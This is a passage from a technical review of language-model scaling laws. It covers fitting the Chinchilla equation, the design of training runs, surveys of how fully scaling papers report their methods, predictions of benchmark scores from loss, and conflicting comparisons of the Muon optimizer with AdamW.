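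The paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits removes most of the visible mismatch with the data, but the refitted constants still fit significantly better. At Chinchilla's scale, the published law implies about 70 tokens per parameter and the refitted one about 20.

The refit estimates β to within about 0.02, but the standard error of B is more than half its value because a change in one constant can offset a change in the other. Raising β by 0.02 and B by 66 percent leaves the data term unchanged at 100 billion tokens and changes it only slightly at nearby amounts. B alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model benefits from data.

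### When every run has the same ratio

The constants become much harder to determine if every run has the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose a study follows the Chinchilla rule and trains all its models at D = kN, with k = 20. Putting this into the Chinchilla equation gives

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

Now only N varies. If α and β are equal, the last two terms combine into one:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

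The runs determine the sum A + B/k^α but not how it divides between A and B. In the following example, α and β are both 0.35 and E is 1.8. The three pairs of constants give exactly the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter:

| A | B | Loss of a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter | Loss of the same model at 200 tokens per parameter | Best tokens per parameter |
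|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,771 | 2.38 | 2.14 | 508 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 2.38 | 2.22 | 23 |
| 600 | 629 | 2.38 | 2.29 | 1.1 |

The last column is calculated from the condition that the two penalties balance at the best size. When the exponents are equal, this gives a best ratio of (B/A)^(1/α). A study with this design could predict the loss of a larger model at 20 tokens per parameter very well without showing whether 20 was a good choice.

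In practice α and β are rarely identical, and in theory any difference between them makes it possible to separate the data term and the size term. When k is constant, the ratio of the data term to the size term is proportional to N^(α−β). The refitted Chinchilla exponents differ by 0.018, so this ratio changes by only 9 percent over a hundredfold range of model sizes, and a little noise in the losses can hide that change.

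Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, calculated how quickly the problem worsens as α and β get closer. They used the condition number, which measures how unevenly the data determine A and B. At a condition number of 100, the worst-determined combination of the two constants is ten times as uncertain as the best-determined one. When every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number grows as 1/(α−β)², so halving the gap between the exponents quadruples it. It was between 1,000 and 10,000 for the published Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments. They proved the same relationship for three other equations, including Kaplan and colleagues'.

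Runs at a second ratio solve the problem by supplying a second sum. If α = β, runs at k₁ and k₂ determine A + B/k₁^α and A + B/k₂^α. Subtracting one from the other eliminates A, so B is the difference between the sums divided by (1/k₁^α − 1/k₂^α). The ratios need to be far apart because a small divisor magnifies any error in the sums. With α = 0.35, the divisor is 0.026 for ratios of 20 and 25, and 0.228 for ratios of 20 and 400, so the same error in the sums causes an almost nine times larger error in B with the closer pair.

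### How much coverage helps

Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the layout of the runs matters by training about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, using text from five datasets. In one design, they trained each model size at the same 12 ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. In the other, they trained ten model sizes on each of 12 amounts of text, from 10 to 276 million tokens, so the ratios ranged from roughly 0.2 to 55. They then fitted four equations to the runs from each design and used them to predict the losses of runs with larger models or more text.

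The design with fixed ratios fitted its own runs better than the grid of sizes and amounts fitted its own (an R² of 0.985 against 0.953), but it did worse on the new runs (0.837 against 0.932). The grid had the lower prediction error in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. These comparisons came from fitting each of 50 combinations of dataset, equation and training stage 30 times from different random starting points, so they were not independent. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations.

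The two designs differed in both layout and range of ratios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Kricheli and colleagues also compared subsets with equal numbers of runs, but the fixed-ratio subsets had too little spread to pass their test for determining A and B. In that comparison, the grid did better for the Chinchilla equation 68.5 percent of the time on average, but only about half the time on the two specialized datasets.

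The advantage was less clear in ten public collections of runs from other studies. At a target condition number of 100, which none of the fixed-ratio subsets met, more varied subsets of the same size won 50 percent of comparisons overall and 47 percent in the five collections of fully trained runs. They won 53 to 76 percent in cases where they met the target and the fixed-ratio subsets did not, but most of these cases used a much looser target of 10,000 or more. The algebra is sound, but the practical benefit for larger models is still uncertain.

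The allocation exponent may depend heavily on which runs are used. For models trained on Wikipedia, fitting the Chinchilla equation gave an exponent of 0.36 with the fixed-ratio runs and 0.68 with the grid. The grid figure is not necessarily better, because that fit put E at zero, the lowest value allowed. Both figures also come from very unusual models, since a model with 5 million parameters and a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens can't have a width of more than 50.

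Kricheli and colleagues also checked 24 published designs against a target condition number of 100, using only each design's ratios of tokens to parameters and an estimate of the data exponent. Eleven passed, including the Chinchilla study, whose ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341. Of the thirteen that failed, three had only one ratio. Most of the thirteen missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their estimates of A and B are weak but not useless. For a new study, Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing the runs evenly between two distant ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with a wide range of model sizes at each.

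An IsoFLOP analysis can avoid this problem because it varies the ratio at every budget, but fitting a parabola introduces a different error. Czech and colleagues used noise-free simulated runs to show that the parabola can give biased results, and they traced extrapolation errors to poorly designed sets of runs. The true IsoFLOP curve is steeper than a parabola far from its lowest point, so an off-center selection of model sizes shifts the estimated minimum.

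To estimate this error roughly, suppose α and β are both 0.35 and the tested sizes span a hundredfold range. If the center of that range is three times the best size, the parabola's minimum is about 3 percent too high. If compute budgets span a 500-fold range and the center moves from a third of the best size at the lowest budget to three times the best size at the highest, the allocation exponent rises by only about 0.01. Choosing different runs changed the Gemstones exponent by far more.

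### Which equation to fit

All these fits depend on an equation for how model size and data combine. Kaplan and colleagues used

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are constants and there is no irreducible loss. When Li and colleagues tried to fit this equation, it consistently gave one token as the best amount of data. They suspect that Kaplan and colleagues left out too many details of their procedure. Another possible reason is that the original equation described models that trained repeatedly on a limited dataset and stopped when they no longer improved, so D had a different meaning.

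The Chinchilla equation adds separate penalties for model size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. For example, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens should lower the loss by exactly as many nats for a 100-million-parameter model as for a 10-billion-parameter one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 runs from the earlier Farseer project, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated how the benefit of data changed with model size directly from neighboring runs, without assuming an equation. Larger models generally gained more from additional data.

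Their own equation, the Skaling law, keeps the Chinchilla terms but raises their sum to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla equation, and with E = 0 and β = 1 it is Kaplan and colleagues' version. To see what k does, call the sum in brackets S and differentiate L with respect to N and then D. The result is

k(k−1) × S^(k−2) × (change in S with N) × (change in S with D)

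S falls as either quantity grows, so both changes are negative and their product is positive. The sign of the whole expression therefore depends on k − 1. If k is less than 1, the expression is negative and larger models gain more from data, as Videau and colleagues observed.

The power k doesn't change the formula for the best model size, because whatever minimizes S also minimizes S^k. The allocation exponent is still β/(α+β), while the loss exponent, after subtracting E, becomes k × αβ/(α+β). In practice, fitting k still changes the allocation because it changes the estimates of the other constants. Videau and colleagues found that, for the largest current compute budgets, the best number of tokens per parameter could differ by a factor of 100 between the Chinchilla and Skaling fits.

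They compared the two equations and a more complex one from the Farseer project, using the Farseer runs and 134 runs of their own. The table gives the average percentage error in predicted loss for models that were both larger and trained on more data than those used in the fit. The "cheap edges" design uses only two kinds of run, small models trained on varied amounts of text and models of varied sizes trained on little text.

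| Runs used in the fit | Compute (FLOPs) | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer runs, full grid | 5.0 × 10²² | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.31 |
| Farseer runs, cheap edges | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 9.82 | 2.37 | 1.51 |
| Own runs, full grid | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 5.17 | 3.98 | 0.70 |
| Own runs, cheap edges | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 14.63 | 4.64 | 1.15 |

At a loss exponent of 0.050, a 5.17 percent error in the loss corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute, and a 0.70 percent error to about 15 percent. The Skaling law did best in every row, but its advantage was negligible with the full Farseer grid. These predictions were also tested on only seven runs in the Farseer data and three in the other set. The evidence is stronger for shorter extrapolations. With the full Farseer grid, the error on 36 runs with larger models was 1.48 percent for the Chinchilla equation and 0.47 percent for the Skaling law.

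The low-compute edges test the Chinchilla equation severely because they consist mostly of runs with extreme ratios, where it is least accurate. The extra constant would help less in a study with runs closer to the best ratio. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives separate support for the new equation. On that project's runs, the Chinchilla equation also fitted poorly at extreme values of N and D, and the Skaling law predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurately.

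The results for the Farseer equation show how hard it is to compare equations fairly. *Practical Scaling Laws* says that this equation has nine constants, that its exponents change with N, and that the Farseer project reported much smaller extrapolation errors with it than with Chinchilla's equation. When Videau and colleagues fitted both to the full grid of Farseer runs, the Farseer equation's error for larger models was 2.37 percent, compared with 1.48 percent for Chinchilla's. Its errors also varied widely when they repeated the fit on different subsets. With nine constants to find, the search may have missed the best fit, in which case the comparison partly depends on how well the search worked.

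Equations that fit almost equally well can also give very different losses for very large models. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla and Farseer equations to the same 117 runs on programming code, with average errors of 1.03 and 0.82 percent. For a model of 1 billion parameters with unlimited data, the equations give losses of 0.24 and 0.23. For a trillion parameters, the Chinchilla equation gives 0.22 and the Farseer equation gives 0.014.

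### Fitting without an equation

Barkeshli and colleagues would drop these equations, arguing that the Chinchilla equation has little theoretical support and often fits much worse than other methods. They prefer to interpolate between runs with a small neural network, which they used to estimate the loss at many closely spaced combinations of N and D. They then took the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. Both this method and kernel regression, which estimates each value from nearby data points, predicted the losses of held-out runs significantly better than the Chinchilla equation.

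A neural network is useful for filling gaps between runs, but nothing constrains its predictions far outside them. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore still fitted ordinary power laws to describe how the best sizes and losses change with compute. Like any fitted power laws, these can be wrong beyond the data. Their exponents for the recovered Chinchilla data were fairly close to those from the Chinchilla equation, so the equation's errors at extreme ratios seem to have little effect on the allocation exponent when a study has many runs on both sides of the best size.

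## What do surveys of the scaling literature show?

Readers can correct for an oversized batch, an uncounted output head or a poor fit only if the paper gives enough detail to reveal it. Many papers don't. In *(Mis)Fitting*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Li and colleagues recorded what 51 scaling papers disclose:

| What the paper provides | Papers | Share of 51 |
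|---|---|---|
| A fitted scaling law with numbers | 45 | 88% |
| A description of the training setup | 40 | 78% |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 | 71% |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 | 57% |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 | 55% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 37% |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 | 33% |

Fifteen of the papers don't report how they counted parameters or FLOPs, and 23 don't describe how they optimized the fit. Only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. Many don't report how many data points went into each fit. Those that do used anywhere from 4 to several hundred, usually fewer than 50.

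### How far to trust the counts

*(Mis)Fitting* gives no rule for choosing its 51 papers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field. An earlier review for Epoch AI, *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), did give one. It left out work from before 2015 and kept papers that reported a scaling law, improved the equations or fitting methods, or tried to explain why scaling works. The newest papers in *(Mis)Fitting* date from 2024, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since.

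The papers also cover many subjects. By the survey's labels, 24 deal only with language models and eight with language models and something else, such as images. The other 19 cover translation and other language tasks, vision, speech, recommendation systems and game playing. This mixture doesn't explain the missing details, though, because nine of the 24 language-model papers (38 percent) share analysis code, almost the same proportion as in the full set. The survey lists no code, checkpoints or scores for some of the most influential work: Kaplan and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study, and the reports on Gopher and Llama 3.

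The summary table lists analysis code for 19 of 51 papers, while the text gives "19 of 42". The paper-by-paper listing supports 51, so the share is 37 percent, not 45. The text also gives the 23 papers without a description of the optimization as "a little over half", which is true of 42 papers but not of 51. Both phrases may be left over from an earlier draft.

Six of the 51 papers did not fit a scaling law. Of the 45 that did, at least 17 did not describe their curve-fitting method.

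Some individual entries are also wrong. The survey lists the Chinchilla study as excluding embeddings from its parameter count, but the study included them. According to the survey's text, the largest model in each study had at most about 7 billion parameters, but its table includes Gopher, which has 280 billion. A few such mistakes would barely change the totals, but it is worth checking any single entry against the original paper before relying on it.

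### The checklist

To improve reporting, Li and colleagues propose a checklist of 24 questions in four groups.

The first group has five questions about the equation. A paper should state the equation's form, the variables it relates, the constants to fit, the principles behind it, and its assumptions about how the variables interact. These assumptions are easy to overlook. The Chinchilla equation, for example, assumes that model size and data don't interact.

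Eight questions concern training. They cover how many models the researchers trained, at which sizes, and on how much data of what kind, including whether any of it was repeated. They also cover how the researchers counted N, D and C, and whether they provide code for the calculation. Others cover how the researchers chose settings such as the batch size and learning rate, what other choices they made (such as width against depth), and whether any of these changed with scale. The last is whether the training code is public. The answers would include most of the known causes of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla allocation exponents.

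The next five cover the step from trained models to data points:

- Are the checkpoints public?
- How many checkpoints from each run enter the fit, and which ones?
- What is the metric, and on what text did the researchers measure it?
- Did they alter the raw values, for example by interpolating between checkpoints?
- If so, is the code for that public?

The last six questions cover the fit itself: the measure of misfit, the search algorithm, the algorithm's settings, its starting values, whether every data point was included, and how the researchers checked the result. They could check it by predicting results for larger models, calculating confidence intervals or measuring goodness of fit. According to the survey's text, most papers did no meaningful check, but its tables list one for about half of them.

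No question mentions the tokenizer or the number of random seeds (repeated runs that differ only in their random starting point), though "other settings" could include both. Li and colleagues also filled in the checklist for their own experiments. They answered the last question by saying that they had only compared their laws with published ones.

### Missing details and wrong results

A result can be correct even if the paper leaves out details. The counts show how hard these studies would be to repeat, but the survey didn't try to repeat most of them. The refits by Li and colleagues show that the omitted choices can change a result, but not how often those choices led to misleading results in the papers that omitted them.

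According to the survey, Kaplan and colleagues described their training setup but not their fitting method. Yet the long warmup and the uncounted output head were both in the setup they described, which is how Porian and colleagues could find and correct them.

The Chinchilla study documents its fit fully, reporting the algorithm, measure of misfit, settings, starting values and a validation. However, the search for the best fit stopped too early, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the losses from a figure to correct the fit. A table of scores would have made this much easier, but only a third of the surveyed papers provide scores or checkpoints.

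Villalobos was more optimistic in 2023. He concluded that loss scales predictably and that its behavior is "relatively independent" of architecture and training settings. He named only the learning-rate schedule as an exception, but batch size and parameter counting have since turned out to matter too.

### How well do scaling laws predict loss?

A second large review, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024; ICML 2025), gives a more favorable picture. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. A family is a set of models that differ only in size and amount of training data, such as Pythia or OPT. For each family, the researchers set aside the largest model, fitted the Chinchilla equation to the others, and compared the largest model's predicted loss with its actual loss.

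The best laws typically came within about 4 percent of the largest model's actual performance. For comparison, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent.

Choshen and colleagues consider an error of 4 percent about as good as anyone could need or expect. Published losses varied by up to 3.5 percent when researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed, and they found no widely adopted change to training that its proponents had justified with a smaller gain. The second point is now doubtful, because attention residuals, which Kimi K3 uses in one form, lowered the loss by 2.3 percent in the 32-layer comparison by Wang and colleagues.

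The guide also says that researchers can distinguish between many design choices even with errors of up to 20 percent. That tolerance is generous for comparing compute requirements, because at a loss exponent of 0.050, without subtracting irreducible loss, a 4 percent error in the loss corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in compute, and a 20 percent error to a factor of 38.

Much of the guide is practical advice:

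- Use losses from throughout training and not only the final ones, but drop the earliest. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.
- Train several models of different sizes, with five as a safe number. A larger model usually helps, but one that happens to turn out unusually well or badly can spoil the fit, and cross-validation on the other models didn't reveal which one was at fault.
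- If the budget allows, train the target model itself for about 30 percent of its run and extrapolate from there.
- If the budget is extremely tight, train one model and borrow the constants for model size from another family. This predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent from a 1-billion-parameter one. For OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, it failed badly. The error was 37 percent when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters and still 15 percent from 30 billion.

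Choshen and colleagues also noticed that the fitted constants vary together. Across families, three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation, and the logarithm of A rose in a straight line with α. They suggest that the equation may have more constants than it needs. But the fitting process could produce such a line by itself. Suppose the runs in each family determine the size term A/N^α well only near some typical size N₀, where its value is t. Then

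ln A = ln t + α ln N₀

and any error in α moves the fit along a straight line. The pattern may therefore show how poorly the runs separate A from α, and say little about how the models scale.

### Why the two reviews differ

Choshen and colleagues tested whether a scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model from the same family, with the same architecture and training data, while *(Mis)Fitting* mostly examines whether others can reproduce a law and the model size it recommends. The Gemstones fits showed that a law can predict loss accurately and still give a poor allocation exponent.

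This also explains their different views of checkpoints from the middle of training. Choshen and colleagues found that these checkpoints greatly improve predictions of loss. Li and colleagues judged fits mainly by the best model size and found the benefit unreliable.

A survey's results also depend on which papers and models it includes. Choshen and colleagues included only model families whose losses were public or available on request and whose largest model had more than 3 billion parameters. Their data therefore came from developers who had trained a whole family and were willing to share its losses. Papers that disclose little made up much of the evidence in *(Mis)Fitting* but could hardly contribute to Choshen and colleagues' guide.

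### Audits from 2026

Two papers from 2026 each audit one step of the process. Kricheli and colleagues drew the 24 designs in their coverage test from 206 candidates, starting with the papers in *(Mis)Fitting*. Only those 24 both fitted a law in N and D and gave enough information to reconstruct their token-to-parameter ratios. A paper could also be excluded for studying another kind of law, so 24 out of 206 doesn't measure how often papers report enough information.

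The 2024 MiniCPM study was one of the designs that failed. It used six ratios from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, which gave only 30 percent of the required spread. The models that Choshen and colleagues collected range from 0.9 to 4,284 tokens per parameter and pass easily. The fitted constants can still be wrong when a design passes, because passing means only that the ratios are spread widely enough.

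Mlodozeniec and Frei checked the fitting step. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the misfit within each one. It discards any box whose limit is above the lowest misfit found so far and splits the others into smaller boxes, until the best fit is provably close to the minimum. On four published datasets, the usual procedure with 3,125 starting points ended with a misfit between 2 and 180 percent above that minimum. On the Llama 3 data, a search from only 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125. A paper that reports only that it used "Approach 3" therefore omits details of the search that affect the result.

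In a third paper from 2026, Lourie and colleagues argue that laws fitted only to small models seem unreliable mainly because of poor tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, varying how many randomly chosen training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they couldn't estimate a law reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

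Small models need a long search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

This may explain the odd recommendation in *(Mis)Fitting* to fix the learning rate, or set it by a formula, instead of searching for the best one at each model size. Li and colleagues found that searching made their fits less stable. They suspected that their search was too coarse, so each model missed its true optimum by a different amount. The results with 4 and 16 settings are consistent with that explanation.

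Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. This is consistent with Porian and colleagues' result, which concerned the allocation exponent rather than how well the laws described loss.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers usually care about loss because they expect models with lower loss to do better at tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how regular that relationship is. It plots score against validation loss for each of 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several text collections.

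They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, as in

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups. On some tasks, scores got worse as loss improved, and on others they rose and then fell or the reverse. Some tasks had a trend with too much noise around it, some had no trend at all, and some had scores that stayed flat before rising suddenly.

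The main text gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another researcher might sort the borderline tasks differently. The 39 percent also describes one study's models and choice of tasks, so it can't be read as the share of all benchmarks that scale predictably. It may still be possible to forecast a task that misses the standard, because a sudden rise may follow a regular S-shaped curve, but the rise is hard to predict from models whose scores are still on the flat part of the curve.

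Small changes to the setup could also reverse a comparison. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the two on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, with the loss measured on two different validation texts:

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on program code |
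|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns used the same models and task scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on RedPajama probably predict code better without being any better at conversation. Measuring loss on code makes their task scores look unimpressive for such a low loss.

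The way researchers set up a task matters as well. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the loss of 200 checkpoints from that study on C4, to put both sets of models on the same axis. Three of the ten tasks behaved differently in the two studies:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in the later one. The earlier study had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences.
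- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the later study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend emerged in the earlier study, where the range was wider.
- Scores on MMLU rose in both studies, but with different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

Lourie, Hu and Cho describe these laws as unreliable under current practice but think better methods might help. The small-model study by Lourie and colleagues relies on one regularity that does seem to hold. It cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures, sizes or tokenizers differ. The comparison of C4 with RedPajama does not meet the same-data condition. Even when the condition is met, the curve from loss to score can have any shape, so a developer could know that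 two designs will score equally at a given loss but not know what the score will be.

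## Why do studies disagree about whether a training recipe keeps its advantage at scale?

Developers usually test a new optimizer, architecture or dataset on small models, then have to guess whether its advantage will hold in a model that costs thousands of times more to train. Researchers express the advantage as a compute multiplier, which is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new recipe needs to reach it.

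The multiplier is the compute the old recipe needs to match the new recipe's loss, divided by the compute the new recipe used. On a plot of loss against compute, it is the horizontal gap between the two curves, measured as a ratio. For example, with 10²⁰ FLOPs the old recipe might reach a loss of 2.500 and the new one 2.469. If the old recipe needs 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach 2.469, the multiplier is 1.3. The old recipe rarely has a run with exactly the loss needed, so *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws straight lines between neighboring runs on logarithmic axes, and extends the last line if the new recipe's loss is lower than any the old recipe reached. A multiplier of 1.4 means the new recipe needs 29 percent less compute, although papers often report it as a 40 percent gain.

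### A shifted curve or a steeper one

Suppose the old recipe's loss follows E + k₀·C^(−f₀) and the new one's follows E + k₁·C^(−f₁), with the same irreducible loss E. With compute C, the new recipe reaches a reducible loss of k₁·C^(−f₁). Setting this equal to the old recipe's reducible loss, solving for the old recipe's compute and dividing by C gives

multiplier = (k₀/k₁)^(1/f₀) × C^(f₁/f₀ − 1)

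If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. The new recipe has shifted the curve without changing its slope. If f₁ is larger than f₀, the multiplier grows with compute, and if it is smaller, the multiplier shrinks. In this example the old recipe's exponent is 0.150 and the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOPs is 1.3:

| New recipe's exponent | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOPs | At 10²² | At 10²⁵ |
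|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| 0.150 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.145 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

A difference of 0.005 in the exponent determines whether the advantage grows by half or turns into a disadvantage. Such a small difference is very hard to measure on small models. If E is 1.7, the first two rows differ by only 0.009 nats at 10²² FLOPs, about 0.4 percent of the loss. Qiu and colleagues estimate that repeating a run with identical settings changes the loss by about 0.1 percent, and poor tuning can easily change it by more.

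Comparing losses directly is also misleading. With equal exponents, the new recipe's lead in this example falls from 0.031 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 0.005 at 10²⁵ because both curves flatten. The lead in nats can therefore shrink while the multiplier stays constant.

### Four studies of Muon

The best-documented dispute concerns Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales the update of each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as one matrix. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which factors as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each of a set of independent directions. It then sets these strengths to one and uses UVᵀ as the update, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate. Computing the factors exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications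 called Newton–Schulz iteration. The related optimizers SOAP and Shampoo also use the matrix structure.

Liu and colleagues, who work on the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Four other studies from that year got smaller and conflicting results: *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues), *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi), *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah and colleagues at Essential AI), and the study by Qiu and colleagues.

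| Study | Model sizes | Batch size in tokens | What it compares | Muon's advantage over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 400,000 or more | Tokens needed at a fixed model size | 1.4 for the smallest model, 1.1 for the largest |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124 million to 720 million | 16,000 to 2 million | Final loss | Depends on weight decay; no ratio given |
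| Shah and colleagues | 100 million to 4 billion | 128,000 to 16 million | Tokens needed at a fixed model size | 1.11 to 1.18, constant or rising with batch size |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 120,000 | Compute needed at 20 tokens per parameter | About 1.4 at every size |

The disagreement is clearest between Wen et al. and Qiu et al., because they used the same widths and depths. If we treat Wen et al.'s token ratio as a compute multiplier, its fall from 1.4 to 1.1 over a roughly 85-fold increase in compute implies that Muon's exponent is about 5 percent lower than AdamW's, for example 0.142 instead of 0.150. Muon's remaining advantage would disappear after another sixfold increase in compute. Wen et al. fitted scaling laws to their runs, and these too predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

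A token ratio and a compute multiplier are the same if an optimizer's only effect is to make each token more useful. Suppose D tokens with Muon are worth mD tokens with AdamW. For a model with N parameters, a Muon run with compute 6ND then matches an AdamW run with compute 6N(mD), so the multiplier is m on either measure. If model size and data should grow in proportion, the best number of tokens per parameter is also m times lower for Muon. Qiu and colleagues estimated the best ratios as 9.6 for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, a factor of 1.3, which fits reasonably well with their multiplier of 1.4. The estimates are noisy, though. The factor was 2.0 at the smallest of their three compute budgets and 1.2 at the largest.

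### What explains the different results

Poor tuning of AdamW probably explains many of the largest speedups claimed for new optimizers. Several papers took their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that for a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Against their own tuned AdamW, none of the other ten optimizers they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast. Poor tuning can't explain why Muon's advantage shrank in one study and not in the other, because Qiu and colleagues also tuned AdamW carefully.

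Weight decay is a more likely cause. The original Muon didn't apply it to the layer matrices, and Liu and colleagues added it. Semenov and colleagues tested both versions at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. The version with weight decay did much better at all three sizes and stayed consistent across their experiments, while the original got worse as models grew. A study that used the original version could conclude that Muon doesn't scale, when the problem was the missing weight decay.

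The amount of weight decay also has to change with model size. In many implementations, each update shrinks the parameters by the learning rate times a weight-decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that the best shrinkage per update falls in proportion to 1/width for AdamW, Muon and Shampoo. AdamW's best learning rate also falls roughly as 1/width, so a constant weight-decay setting gives the right shrinkage. Muon's best learning rate for the layer matrices barely depends on width, so a constant setting keeps the shrinkage nearly the same at every width, which is too strong for wide models.

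This may well have happened in the study by Wen and colleagues. They kept a setting constant across sizes if a single value came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss at every size. Most settings met this criterion, and for Muon they retuned only the learning rate. They extrapolated the settings for their largest model, which is three times as wide as their smallest, and the full search they describe as a check was for AdamW.

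The tolerance of 0.0064 nats is small, but so are the differences between optimizers. The study's longest run with 1.2 billion parameters used 193 billion tokens. According to the refitted Chinchilla equation, a token ratio of 1.4 would lower the loss of such a run by about 0.018 nats, and a ratio of 1.1 by about 0.005. Settings that raised Muon's loss by just 0.013 nats would therefore be enough to reduce the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.1.

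Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of the scaling rule directly. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and used µP to adjust the learning rate for width, with weight decay proportional to 1/width. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rule that suits AdamW, its multiplier fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters, close to what Wen and colleagues had found. When they kept both constant, the advantage disappeared even faster. Halving or doubling the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models gave no improvement beyond the noise.

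These tests favor the constant multiplier, but only over a sevenfold range of model sizes. The best learning rate still fell slowly as models grew, and Qiu and colleagues warn that their rule may break down at larger scales.

Batch size also matters, since Muon tolerates large batches better than AdamW. Shah and colleagues trained models of 500 million parameters with 13 batch sizes and found that Muon kept its advantage far beyond the critical batch size. But batch size can't explain the gap between Wen and colleagues' results and those of Qiu and colleagues, because the study with larger batches found a smaller advantage for Muon.

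Batch size helps explain why two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, beat Muon in the study by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues point out that the most thorough tuning in that study used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and optimizers that average over more gradients do well. The runs at 720 million parameters used larger batches, but their learning rates were 0.001 to 0.002, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar model size.

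Shah and colleagues found that AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2, whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's grew with model size. But developers train larger models to reach lower losses, and this comparison doesn't show how the ratio changes at those losses. Each model also had a single token budget and several target losses, so many of the measurements must have been taken partway through a run. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers' loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate decays, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

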